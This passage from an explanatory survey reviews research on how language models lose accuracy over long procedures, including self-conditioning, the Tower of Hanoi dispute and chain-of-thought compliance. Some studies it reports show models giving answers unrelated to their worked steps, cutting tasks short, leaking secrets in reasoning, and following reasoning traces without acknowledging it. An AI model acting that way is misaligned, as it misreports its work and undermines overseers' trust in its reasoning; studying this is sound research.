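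Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which the paper attributes to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. The paper calls this second effect self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make errors when it reads its own earlier errors.

Increasing model size largely solved the first problem. Accuracy after an error-free history improved with size, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100. But all three still showed self-conditioning, getting worse as the share of planted errors rose, and across the models tested the effect seemed to grow with size. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern they find in the text, including a pattern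 of mistakes.

Self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon as the formula defines it, because an error-free run contains no earlier errors for the model to copy. Qwen3-32B's early failures must therefore have another cause. Self-conditioning matters after the first mistake, if the procedure could otherwise recover or if one conversation covers many separate cases. If a shop handled 100 refund requests in one conversation, a miscount in the tenth could make errors more likely in the 90 that follow.

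Written reasoning stopped earlier errors from lowering the accuracy of the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. With reasoning mode on, the models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Accuracy may have stayed stable because reinforcement learning had trained the models to get answers right instead of producing the most likely text, or because the software deleted their earlier reasoning before each new turn.

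Other remedies worked less well. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still did worse after a history of errors. Asking models to check their previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available for the conversation. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode gained almost nothing from this instruction and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns.

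In a later experiment, described in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3 models a stream of up to 400 records and asked them to number each one, copy its code, add two integers and flag any repeated code. Partway through each of 20 runs of the 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning mode off, Serval raised one record number by ten. The model continued from the wrong number every time. When each later message stated the last correct number, the model returned to the right count within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

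Adding other text to the messages made this model less reliable. It numbered the records perfectly over 8,000 steps when the messages contained only the records, but made numbering errors in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text came before each record. When Serval repeated the task's rules before each record, the model made errors in spotting repeated codes within the first 25 steps of every run, though Serval tried this in only a few runs.

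Late in the runs, the 32-billion-parameter model made those repeated-code errors at about one twenty-eighth the rate of the 8-billion-parameter model. Counting every kind of error, 6 of the larger model's 20 runs were error-free through all 400 steps, while 5 went wrong within the first 25. If the error rate were constant, 6 error-free runs would suggest only one or two failures that early. Serval cautions that this pattern needs replication, but it fits the view in *The Horizon Gap* that long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly.

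Removing an error from a model's history does not always fix the problem, because the error may have changed something outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped models partway through planning tasks after they had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. A note identifying the error and giving the correct value raised the share of remaining entries they got right from 51% to 66%, compared with a neutral note of the same length. Rewriting the history as if the correct value had been entered, while leaving the wrong one in the plan, lowered the share from 50% to 44%. Similarly, deleting a wrong refund decision from the conversation would not bring back money the shop had already paid.

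### How many steps fit into one turn

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn and still report the right total at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested got beyond six words, including DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, and Kimi-K2, with about a trillion. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words, while R1, its reasoning version, could process more than 100. R1 is no larger than DeepSeek-V3, so the gain came from training and written reasoning.

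The results for leading reasoning models date from 2025. The last two columns of this table use the horizon formula to estimate the error rate behind each result and the number of steps the model could complete with a 99% chance of success:

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Estimated error rate per step | Estimated steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 | 98 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 | 19 |
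| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 5 |

GPT-5's 2,176 steps were remarkable, since large models without written reasoning had failed at the same task after a handful. But someone who needs 99% reliability could count on GPT-5 for fewer than 100 steps. These estimates are rough, because reasoning models can correct themselves and may not make errors at a constant rate. Sinha and colleagues also ran the leading models on only 20 to 50 samples each, and even 50 correct totals in a row would be compatible with a 6% failure rate. The developers had not published the sizes of these four models, so the differences between their results don't show the effect of size.

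A model can in principle add many numbers in parallel, so the sum might not require a long sequence of steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, where each product depends more heavily on the one before. The results were similar. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but could multiply considerably longer chains with it.

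In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard method for turning data into a short code. The model has about 117 billion parameters and uses a little over 5 billion of them per token. It had to make 196 tool calls in order and carry four exact numbers from each call to the next. If each step were correct 99% of the time, about 14% of runs would succeed. With the main provider, 34 runs produced a result, and 21 of those (62%) were correct.

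Another 71 runs produced no result. In some, the model looped or stopped early, and Pai and Xian abandoned others during development. Counting all 105 runs lowers the success rate to 20%. The two success rates correspond to step accuracies of about 99.75% and 99.2%. By either count, the model was very accurate at single steps but too unreliable over the whole procedure to use without checking its results.

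In seven of the long runs, the model skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation. Independent errors would almost never produce this pattern, so some of the errors were not random. Success also collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from the text it read at each step. Sinha and colleagues had removed earlier reasoning without such a collapse, so what is safe to remove depends on the model and the task.

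Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. *LongCoT* is a benchmark of 2,500 problems in subjects such as chemistry and chess, each chaining together steps that leading models can handle individually. When the benchmark was released, the best score was 9.8%, by GPT 5.2. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests models on realistic computer work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of its tasks lasting less than 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10% of those in the longest group, which lasted 137 to 163 minutes. Longer tasks may also contain harder steps, so accumulated errors may not explain the whole decline.

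*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on code for 3D worlds in which one event must physically cause the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The same model's score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The software around a model can therefore affect how well it handles long sequences.

### From running sums to real procedures

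Sinha and colleagues conclude that continued investment in scaling may be worth the cost even when gains on short tests look small. By scaling, they mean both larger models and more computing power used for written reasoning. Larger models in the same family ran longer before failing and performed better in long conversations, which supports the claim that size helps. But size did not remove self-conditioning, and among models without written reasoning, even the largest failed after a few steps in a single turn. Taking "scaling" to mean only more parameters would therefore overstate what the GPT-5 result shows.

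Adding computing power in other ways did not help as much. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote over several answers from a Gemma 3 model at each turn, accuracy improved only slightly, even though the answers together used as many tokens as one written chain of thought.

Their test also leaves open whether, in other kinds of work, accuracy falls faster with length than the formula predicts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes a model in which the error rate at step d is ε₀ + γd/L, so it rises steadily from ε₀ at a rate set by the constants γ and L. Adding up these rates shows that the chance of completing m steps without an error is at most exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L)). This limit falls faster than pⁿ because of the m² term.

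On one set of puzzles, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time when the shortest solution had 10 moves and 34% of the time when it had 30. If its error rate per move had been constant, it would have been right about 47% of the time at 30 moves. However, the model had to find the moves as well as carry them out, and GPT-4o is an old model. Guo and colleagues also assumed the separate values of γ and L, because their data determined only the ratio between them.

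Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Every step is the same kind of lookup and addition, and the model is always given the next word. Real procedures have branches, and a model may have several acceptable ways to proceed. The researchers also read through failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks to see whether self-conditioning occurs there, and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They made these judgements by hand, and a model that keeps repeating a bad plan may do so for other reasons.

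Real work may not have a definite number of steps to put into the formula. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so errors may cause a long run as well as result from it. In its main example, a model took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the conversation. Average accuracy over all 98 would be a poor measure of the harm, because nearly all of it depended on those two.

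## Tests that give the model the whole procedure

A model may get a hard maths problem wrong because it doesn't know a method or because it carries one out badly. Several benchmarks rule out the first explanation by putting the whole method in the prompt. A failure then suggests that the model misread the instructions, made a mistake in carrying them out or misreported the result. These tests are also closer to a real protocol than the running sum used by Sinha and colleagues, because the steps can differ from one another and may depend on a result from several steps earlier.

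### A procedure that refers back

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, used procedures that need only arithmetic. Each one stores two input numbers, x and y, as S₁ and S₂. Every later step combines two stored values by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division and stores the result under a new name. The model must return the last result. Here is the paper's own illustration, with 6 and 3 as the inputs:

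| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S₃ = S₁ + S₂ | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| 2 | S₄ = S₃ − S₂ | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| 3 | S₅ = S₄ ÷ S₂ | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 |
| 4 | S₆ = S₅ × S₃ | 2 × 9 = 18 |
| 5 | S₇ = S₆ − S₄ | 18 − 6 = 12 |

The last step needs S₄, which comes from step 2. A model that uses S₅ by mistake gets 18 − 2 = 16, even though its subtraction is correct.

These five steps simplify to x²/y, and 6²/3 is 12. A model could therefore return the right answer without following the procedure. Panda and colleagues mainly score the first answer a model gives, so their headline figures measure answer accuracy rather than adherence to the procedure.

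### Accuracy from 5 to 95 steps

Panda and colleagues generated 55,000 examples and tested 15 models with downloadable weights, ranging from 1.5 billion parameters to 1.1 trillion (Kimi K2.5). Average accuracy fell from 63% on procedures with 5 steps to 20% on those with 95. Six models lost more than 55 percentage points, including Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Two models with 7 billion parameters hardly declined, because they got almost nothing right at any length.

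The average fell much less than the horizon formula predicts. If every step had the same accuracy, the 63% score over five steps would imply a step accuracy of about 91%, and the chance of completing 95 steps would be about 0.02%. The actual score of 20% suggests that the average combines cases where models almost always fail long procedures with cases where long procedures are not much harder than short ones. Several models did keep high accuracy on long procedures that used only addition or only subtraction.

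The models also did worse when steps could refer further back. Extending the reach from one earlier result to seven lowered average accuracy by almost 24 points. The longer reach may not explain the whole drop, because some of the shortest-reach procedures repeated a single operation, while all the longer-reach ones mixed the four operations. Mixed procedures scored about 22 points lower than single-operation ones, so mixing operations could account for much of the drop unless the baseline left out the single-operation procedures.

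### Missing answers, early answers and skipped steps

Some of the lost accuracy came from outputs with no usable answer. Models had to put the result between two answer tags, and the share of outputs with a tagged answer fell by nearly 25 percentage points as procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it fell by 61 points.

Other models answered before doing the work. On one problem with the inputs 8 and 7, Mistral-7B answered 12, worked through every step correctly to reach 8, and then repeated that the answer was 12. On the same problem, Olmo-3-7B answered 42, the number the prompt uses to illustrate the answer format. Models almost never corrected a wrong first answer. Giving credit for any correct answer in the output raised scores by only about 0.03 percentage points.

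On longer procedures, models also tended to write out fewer steps than the procedure had. As procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of outputs with the correct number of steps fell by 54 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 20 for Kimi K2.5. Panda and colleagues counted steps by searching for the word "Step" followed by a number, so a model that labeled its steps differently would appear to have skipped some.

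The prompt also contains two instructions that no model, whatever its size, could follow together: show every intermediate step, and output only the tagged answer. gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate of the 15 models, often returned an answer without the steps, which follows the second instruction but breaks the first.

### Accuracy by model size

Averaged over all lengths and settings, the 15 models scored as follows:

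| Parameters | Models tested | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 4 billion | 2 | 3.9% | 38.6% |
| 7 billion | 4 | 1.5% | 49.0% |
| 14 billion | 3 | 31.0% | 46.4% |
| 24 to 30 billion | 3 | 12.1% | 47.2% |
| 120 billion to 1.1 trillion | 3 | 56.3% | 60.0% |

The three largest models had the three highest scores. Scores also rose with size among the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the only family that can be compared at three sizes. Those with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 4%, 20% and 31%.

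Below 100 billion parameters, however, size was a poor guide to which model would do best. The four 7-billion-parameter models scored from 1.5% to 49.0%, and the best of them, OpenThinker2-7B, beat all six models with between 14 and 30 billion. Among the three largest models, accuracy fell slightly as total size rose. gpt-oss-120b came first with 60.0%, although it has fewer active parameters than any of the 7-billion-parameter models. Because the models differ in training as well as size, none of these reversals refutes the never-worse reading. The top score matters more for the threshold reading, and it is far below a rate that a shop could rely on.

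### Very large and very small numbers

Scores were about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, probably partly because of the numbers involved. In procedures that used only multiplication, the median correct answer was about 6 × 10³¹ and the largest was above 10¹⁹⁰. Panda and colleagues marked an answer correct if it matched the reference after rounding to three decimal places. To match the median answer, a model would have to get all 32 digits before the decimal point right, while ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps only about 16. Division has a related difficulty, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies rounding errors from earlier steps.

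The same rule is very lenient with tiny answers. It rounds any positive value below 0.0005 to zero, and some division procedures ended in values around 10⁻⁴⁴, so a model could be marked correct for answering 0 without doing the work. The scores for multiplication and division therefore reflect the scoring rule and skill with long numbers as well as the ability to follow steps. However, larger answers did not consistently go with more errors across models, and accuracy declined with length for both whole numbers and decimals.

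Panda and colleagues ran each setting once, without tools, always selecting the most probable token. They didn't test closed frontier models, such as the leading ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their results are good evidence that many open models lose accuracy on long written procedures, but don't show how well the best current models would do.

### Exact sequences and changes of order

Accuracy also fell with length in an earlier study. In 2024, Fujisawa and colleagues tested seven models on ProcBench, their benchmark of simple text and number tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a completely correct sequence of states in 65.6% of cases with 2 to 6 steps, and in 33.3% of those with 17 to 25. The smaller o1-mini did better on the short cases (72.2%) but worse on the long ones (21.4%), so testing only short procedures would have led someone to choose the wrong model for long ones.

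Not all of these failures came from accumulated errors. o1-preview went wrong at the first step in almost the same share of cases at every length, which is consistent with the model sometimes misreading the task or its format. Fujisawa and colleagues used GPT-4o to convert every response into a standard format before scoring, so some errors may come from the conversion. All seven models are now old, so the scores are mainly useful as history.

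Both benchmarks list the steps in the order the model should follow them. Real protocols often require jumps, for example from step 3 to step 7 if a check fails. Reicin (2026) tested such jumps with reworded *Jeopardy!* quiz questions in *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, an honours thesis at Emory University. Six open models had to answer a list of questions either in the order given or in an order that jumped around the list. Across 10,000 evaluations, jumping cut accuracy by up to 72% relative to the baseline. Between 33% and 60% of the failures came from breaking the order rather than from lacking the knowledge to answer.

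Reicin then tried prompts that made the model plan first or spelled out the path through the list, with up to 300 questions in a prompt. These structured prompts raised the share of required steps that models attempted from about 21% to about 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to about 22%. An output that covers nearly every step may therefore have most of them wrong, and a checker that looks only for missing steps would not catch these errors. Models also did about 17% better with paths they had generated themselves than with supplied paths in the same format, which is a drawback for a business that wants a model to follow a path somebody else has written.

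### The Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied

The best-known dispute about tests of this kind began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another using a third. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one.

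The standard method for solving the Tower of Hanoi is recursive. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, and then the n − 1 disks onto the largest. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The models solved small puzzles, began to decline at seven or eight disks, and then failed almost completely. Near that point they began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of space left. Shojaee and colleagues then added the recursive method to the prompt as pseudocode, an outline of a program for human readers. They expected this to help, since carrying out a method should take less work than finding one. The models still failed at about the same number of disks.

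The pseudocode may not have helped because the models already knew this famous method. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap ends of a row by sliding or jumping into the one empty space. Giving the models the algorithm again brought no meaningful improvement.

The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence about following a procedure than it seems. The supplied pseudocode describes a backtracking search, which tries moves one at a time and goes back when it reaches a dead end. It tells the model how to search for a solution but not which moves to make, so much of the difficulty of solving the puzzle remains. Both prompts also said only that the model "can use" the algorithm as a scratchpad, so a model that ignored it did not violate any instruction.

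In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on a single move evidently depended on the size of the puzzle, perhaps because small versions are common in training data. A constant error rate per move would also make the share of puzzles solved fall steeply, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of an error-free run, but it doesn't fit the detailed results. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. One error in every 45 moves would spoil about half of all five-disk puzzles, yet the model solved almost all of those. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks after getting past move 100 with ten.

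### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, blames most of these failures on the experiment's design. One objection is that the models' 64,000-token limit, at about 10 tokens per move, leaves room to list every move for twelve disks but not for thirteen. Lawsen concedes that most models failed at fewer than nine disks, and suggests that they cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the list too long.

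In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models made wrong moves early. With ten disks, the first error typically came within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves. Stopping early does not by itself produce a wrong move, so this is a good reply for failures of that kind. If a protocol requires every move, a model that stops halfway has not followed it, whatever the reason.

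Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random token sampling caused the failures. They ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always output the most probable token, and it failed slightly earlier. At eight disks its accuracy fell to near zero, compared with 18.2% under ordinary sampling. Panda and colleagues used the most probable token throughout, so some of their reasoning models might have scored higher with sampling.

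Lawsen was right that the original study counted unsolvable cases of another puzzle, River Crossing, as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and there is no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The revised version of the study leaves these cases out. Shojaee and colleagues kept their conclusion about the puzzle because the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

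Lawsen also asked models to write a program that prints the 15-disk solution, instead of listing its 32,767 moves themselves. Several models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. These models clearly knew the recursive method, but the computer running the program carries it out.

Shojaee and colleagues had excluded tools because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data and because they wanted to test the model's own step-by-step work. Both sides have a point because they measure different things. Asking for the program is the better choice for someone who needs the correct moves. But the program's success does little to predict how a model will handle a procedure whose steps require judgement, such as deciding whether a customer's complaint describes a defect.

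### What replications found

Two later studies tested whether the length of the answer caused the failures. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, in ten trials at each size. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with problems starting at four disks. In most of those trials, the copies made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

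On River Crossing, the same model did far better than the original study had suggested. With a boat that holds four, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which took up to 200 correct moves. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, and very few solutions exist for these. The number of steps alone therefore does not determine how hard a procedure is for a model.

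*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) found the same collapse on the Tower of Hanoi with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models, and none of the outputs hit the token limit. Su and colleagues also let Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 move the disks through a software tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position each time. With the tool, the models no longer had to keep track of the disks, yet they failed on smaller puzzles than they had without it and often got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each test only once. The tool did much less than Lawsen's programs, because the model still had to choose every move.

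In both replications, the models had to find the moves themselves. The results are evidence against output length being the whole explanation, but neither replication tested whether supplying the method helps.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave newer models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the optimal strategy for both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and tested them without tools. Models generally did better when asked for each move in a separate request than when asked for the whole solution at once, though on larger puzzles GPT-5.2 did better with several moves per request than with one.

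The separate requests also made it possible to measure the error rate at each step. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate was no higher than 8% on any step. On Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but on large enough puzzles the model got a few steps wrong more than half the time, which a high average step accuracy would have hidden. A majority vote over repeated attempts could not fix those steps, because the model kept making the same wrong move.

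Pushkin and Abbé got past many of these hard steps by having the model predict eight moves ahead and by comparing predictions that started from neighbouring positions. On the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves, this raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76%. GPT-5.2 solved puzzles of 288 moves in all 50 runs. Because o4-mini stayed the same size, its gain came from how the software arranged and compared the requests.

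The hard steps were largely different for each model. A business that replaces its model, even with a larger one, would therefore need to retest every step it had found to be safe.

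## Whether the reasoning itself follows the protocol

Most of the tests described so far scored results, such as a final number or a list of moves, but a reasoning protocol also prescribes the reasoning that leads to a result. This raises the separate questions of whether the chain of thought takes the required form and whether the written steps determine the answer. In the refund check, a model could write four correctly headed lines that its decision did not depend on. It could also reason in a form the shop had forbidden and still base its decision entirely on what it wrote.

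### Instructions about the form of the reasoning

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 300 questions, mostly in maths and science, with one instruction about how to reason. Each instruction told the model to reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capital letters or use no commas. Software could check all of these, so no language model had to act as judge.

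Kwon and colleagues tested six open reasoning models with between 14 and 671 billion parameters. On average, only 15.6% of the chains of thought complied with the instructions. When the same instructions applied to reasoning written in the main response, 57.3% of the responses complied. Qwen3-235B had the highest compliance in the response, at 78.7%, but only 25.0% of its chains of thought complied. The researchers suggest that training may explain the low compliance in the chains of thought, because reinforcement learning rewards right answers and places little constraint on the text that leads to them.

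All six models scored zero when told to write their chain of thought in JSON or in capital letters. There were only 47 JSON questions and 43 on capitals, so by the rule of three the true compliance rates could be as high as 6% or 7%. Still, the largest model had 48 times as many parameters as the smallest and did no better on either instruction. When told which language to reason in, every model complied more than 27% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 always did.

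The word-limit scores are harder to interpret. Kwon and colleagues set the limit so that 20% of the chains a model writes without any instruction would already meet it. A model that ignores the limit should therefore score about 20%, and only a higher score is evidence of compliance. But in the final benchmark they used the limits calculated for gpt-oss-120b, which typically writes the shortest chains of the six models, so the 20% baseline fits only that model. A wordier model that ignored the limit would score lower, and would have to shorten its reasoning more to comply.

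Compliance was also lower on harder questions. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its compliance on a set of questions averaged 0.78, though each model's correlation is based on only five sets. If the same holds for workplace protocols, models will stray from them most on difficult cases. Telling a model that its reasoning had broken the instruction and letting it try again raised compliance, but it stayed below 45% for every model.

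### Larger models improve the answer more than the reasoning

The six models came from several developers, so their scores can't isolate the effect of size. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, tested two model families on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as including certain keywords. They scored the chain of thought and the final answer separately:

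| Model | Parameters | Compliance in the reasoning | Compliance in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 34% | 70% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 36% | 85% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 39% | 87% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 38% | 90% |
| Phi 4 | 3.8 billion | 39% | 58% |
| Phi 4 | 14 billion | 42% | 92% |

These four Qwen3 models are fairly comparable because all were trained by distillation. From the smallest to the largest, compliance rose by 20 percentage points in the final answer but by only 4 in the reasoning. Even the low reasoning scores may overstate compliance, because a long chain of thought can meet some instructions, such as a minimum length, by accident.

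Puerto and colleagues also gave the models a secret and told them not to repeat it in their reasoning. On one of two such tests, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 26 out of 100 for keeping secrets out of its reasoning, and the one with 14 billion scored 12. Their scores for the final answer were 74 and 99.9. The final answers alone would suggest that the larger model had almost solved the problem, although it leaked more in its reasoning. Of the two Phi 4 models, the larger leaked less in its reasoning, scoring 75 to the smaller one's 12, so greater size does not consistently make such leaks worse.

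### Training a model to reason as instructed

Kwon and colleagues tried to improve compliance by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, or training it further, on 238 of its own outputs after rewriting the reasoning to follow the instructions. Compliance in the reasoning rose from 0.11 to 0.27, while answer accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Adding another 715 examples raised compliance to 0.44 but lowered accuracy to 0.68. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on other questions.

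Puerto and colleagues saw a steeper trade-off. Their training raised compliance in the reasoning of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 39% to 76%, but its accuracy on maths problems fell from 41% to 23%, even when they switched off the extra training before the model wrote its final answer.

A later method avoided most of this loss. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a chain of thought the model wrote itself. An editor, either a short program or GPT-5, finds the first place where the chain breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor corrects the next violation in the same way. Training then makes the corrected tokens more likely and is designed to leave the rest of the model's behaviour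 unchanged.

They trained Qwen3-32B in several ways and tested it on the six ReasonIF instructions, on three instructions absent from the training, and on olympiad maths problems without any instruction about the reasoning:

| Training | Trained instructions | New instructions | Olympiad accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| A fixed set of corrections | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| New corrections throughout training | 97% | 34% | 59% |
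| Imitating GPT-5's complete responses | 92% | 63% | 43% |

The model stayed the same size throughout, so its failures on ReasonIF do not show that it had too few parameters to comply. Reinforcement learning with a reward for compliance worked less well. Compliance reached 64% on the trained instructions but stayed at zero for JSON, probably because no attempt earned the reward.

The new instructions are the tests most similar to a reasoning protocol. One requires four labelled sections in a fixed order: question analysis, answer draft, answer verification and final answer. The training that did best on familiar instructions did much worse than the fixed set of corrections on the new ones, so a high score on familiar instructions is a poor predictor of how a model will handle a new protocol.

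A model can also produce every step of a procedure without performing the steps properly. In another experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to draft a response, review it against the user's requirements and revise it if the review found a violation. The untrained model never completed this procedure, while the trained one did so in 92% of responses. But of 631 first drafts that broke a requirement, the trained model flagged and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so the procedure repaired about 11% of the faulty drafts.

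Some models also write out their reasoning when told not to. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode switched off, still wrote explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. A strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers to roughly 40%, averaged over five models, but lowered accuracy on these questions by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the written steps seem to matter only for some answers.

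### Changing one written step

The argument for larger models assumes that the steps a model writes determine its answer. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested this with a puzzle in which every intermediate state is known. Four letters start in four numbered boxes, and the model must track them through a list of between 2 and 24 swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each. Xin then replaced one arrangement in the model's solution with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue from there. Here is a short example:

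| Step | Original arrangement | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1. Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| 2. Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | D C A B (the edit) |
| 3. Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | D C B A |

If the model answers D C B A, it has followed the edit, so its answer depends on the written step. If it answers B C D A, the correct arrangement, it must have worked through the earlier swaps again.

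In Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters, the answer followed the edit 16% of the time before post-training and 18% after. At 14 billion parameters, the rates were 97% and 100%, respectively. The rate also rose with size in the Gemma 3 family, from 27% to 98%, and in the Llama 3 family, from 7% to 73%.

Across all 25 models in the study, this rate correlated at 0.99 with the models' ability to do the task, measured as the share of unedited runs in which every arrangement was correct up to the point of the edit. Models of different sizes but similar ability had similar rates. For example, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion both followed the edit 85% of the time.

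Such a close link could arise for a trivial reason, because a model that can't track the boxes can't carry an edit through to the answer either. Xin therefore repeated the analysis using only the problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to the place of the edit. The last column of this table shows the result for the post-trained Qwen3 models:

| Parameters | Follows the edit | Returns to the correct arrangement | Other wrong arrangement | No valid answer | Follows the edit, earlier steps correct |
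|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 18% | 3% | 55% | 24% | 44% |
| 1.7 billion | 85% | 1% | 7% | 6% | 86% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 2% | 7% | 0% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 94% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The rate still rose with size, and Xin concludes that a small model's answer depends less on its steps even when it gets them right. The other columns suggest a simpler explanation, that small models make more mistakes in the steps after the edit. If the smallest model had worked out the answer independently of the written steps, it would have returned to the correct arrangement, but it almost never did. It mostly made further mistakes or gave no valid answer. The control ensures only that the steps before the edit were correct, and the model must also get the later ones right for its answer to follow the edit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence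 that larger models carry out the remaining steps more accurately from whatever is written, but weaker evidence that they depend on the text more.

Compression could explain all of the gap in one comparison where a larger model scored lower than a smaller one. On unedited problems with 24 swaps, the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly 69% of the time, against 85% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Xin compressed the models that did not fit on a 16-gigabyte graphics card, almost certainly including the 8-billion-parameter one. Compressing the smaller model in the same way lowered its score to 68%.

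Xin ran the Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode off, so these results are about steps written in an ordinary response. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a related effect in models that reason before responding. Three such models included an expected element in more than 99% of their responses. When researchers inserted text opposing this element into the chain of thought, the Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 included it between 26% and 44% of the time.

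### When larger models need their steps less

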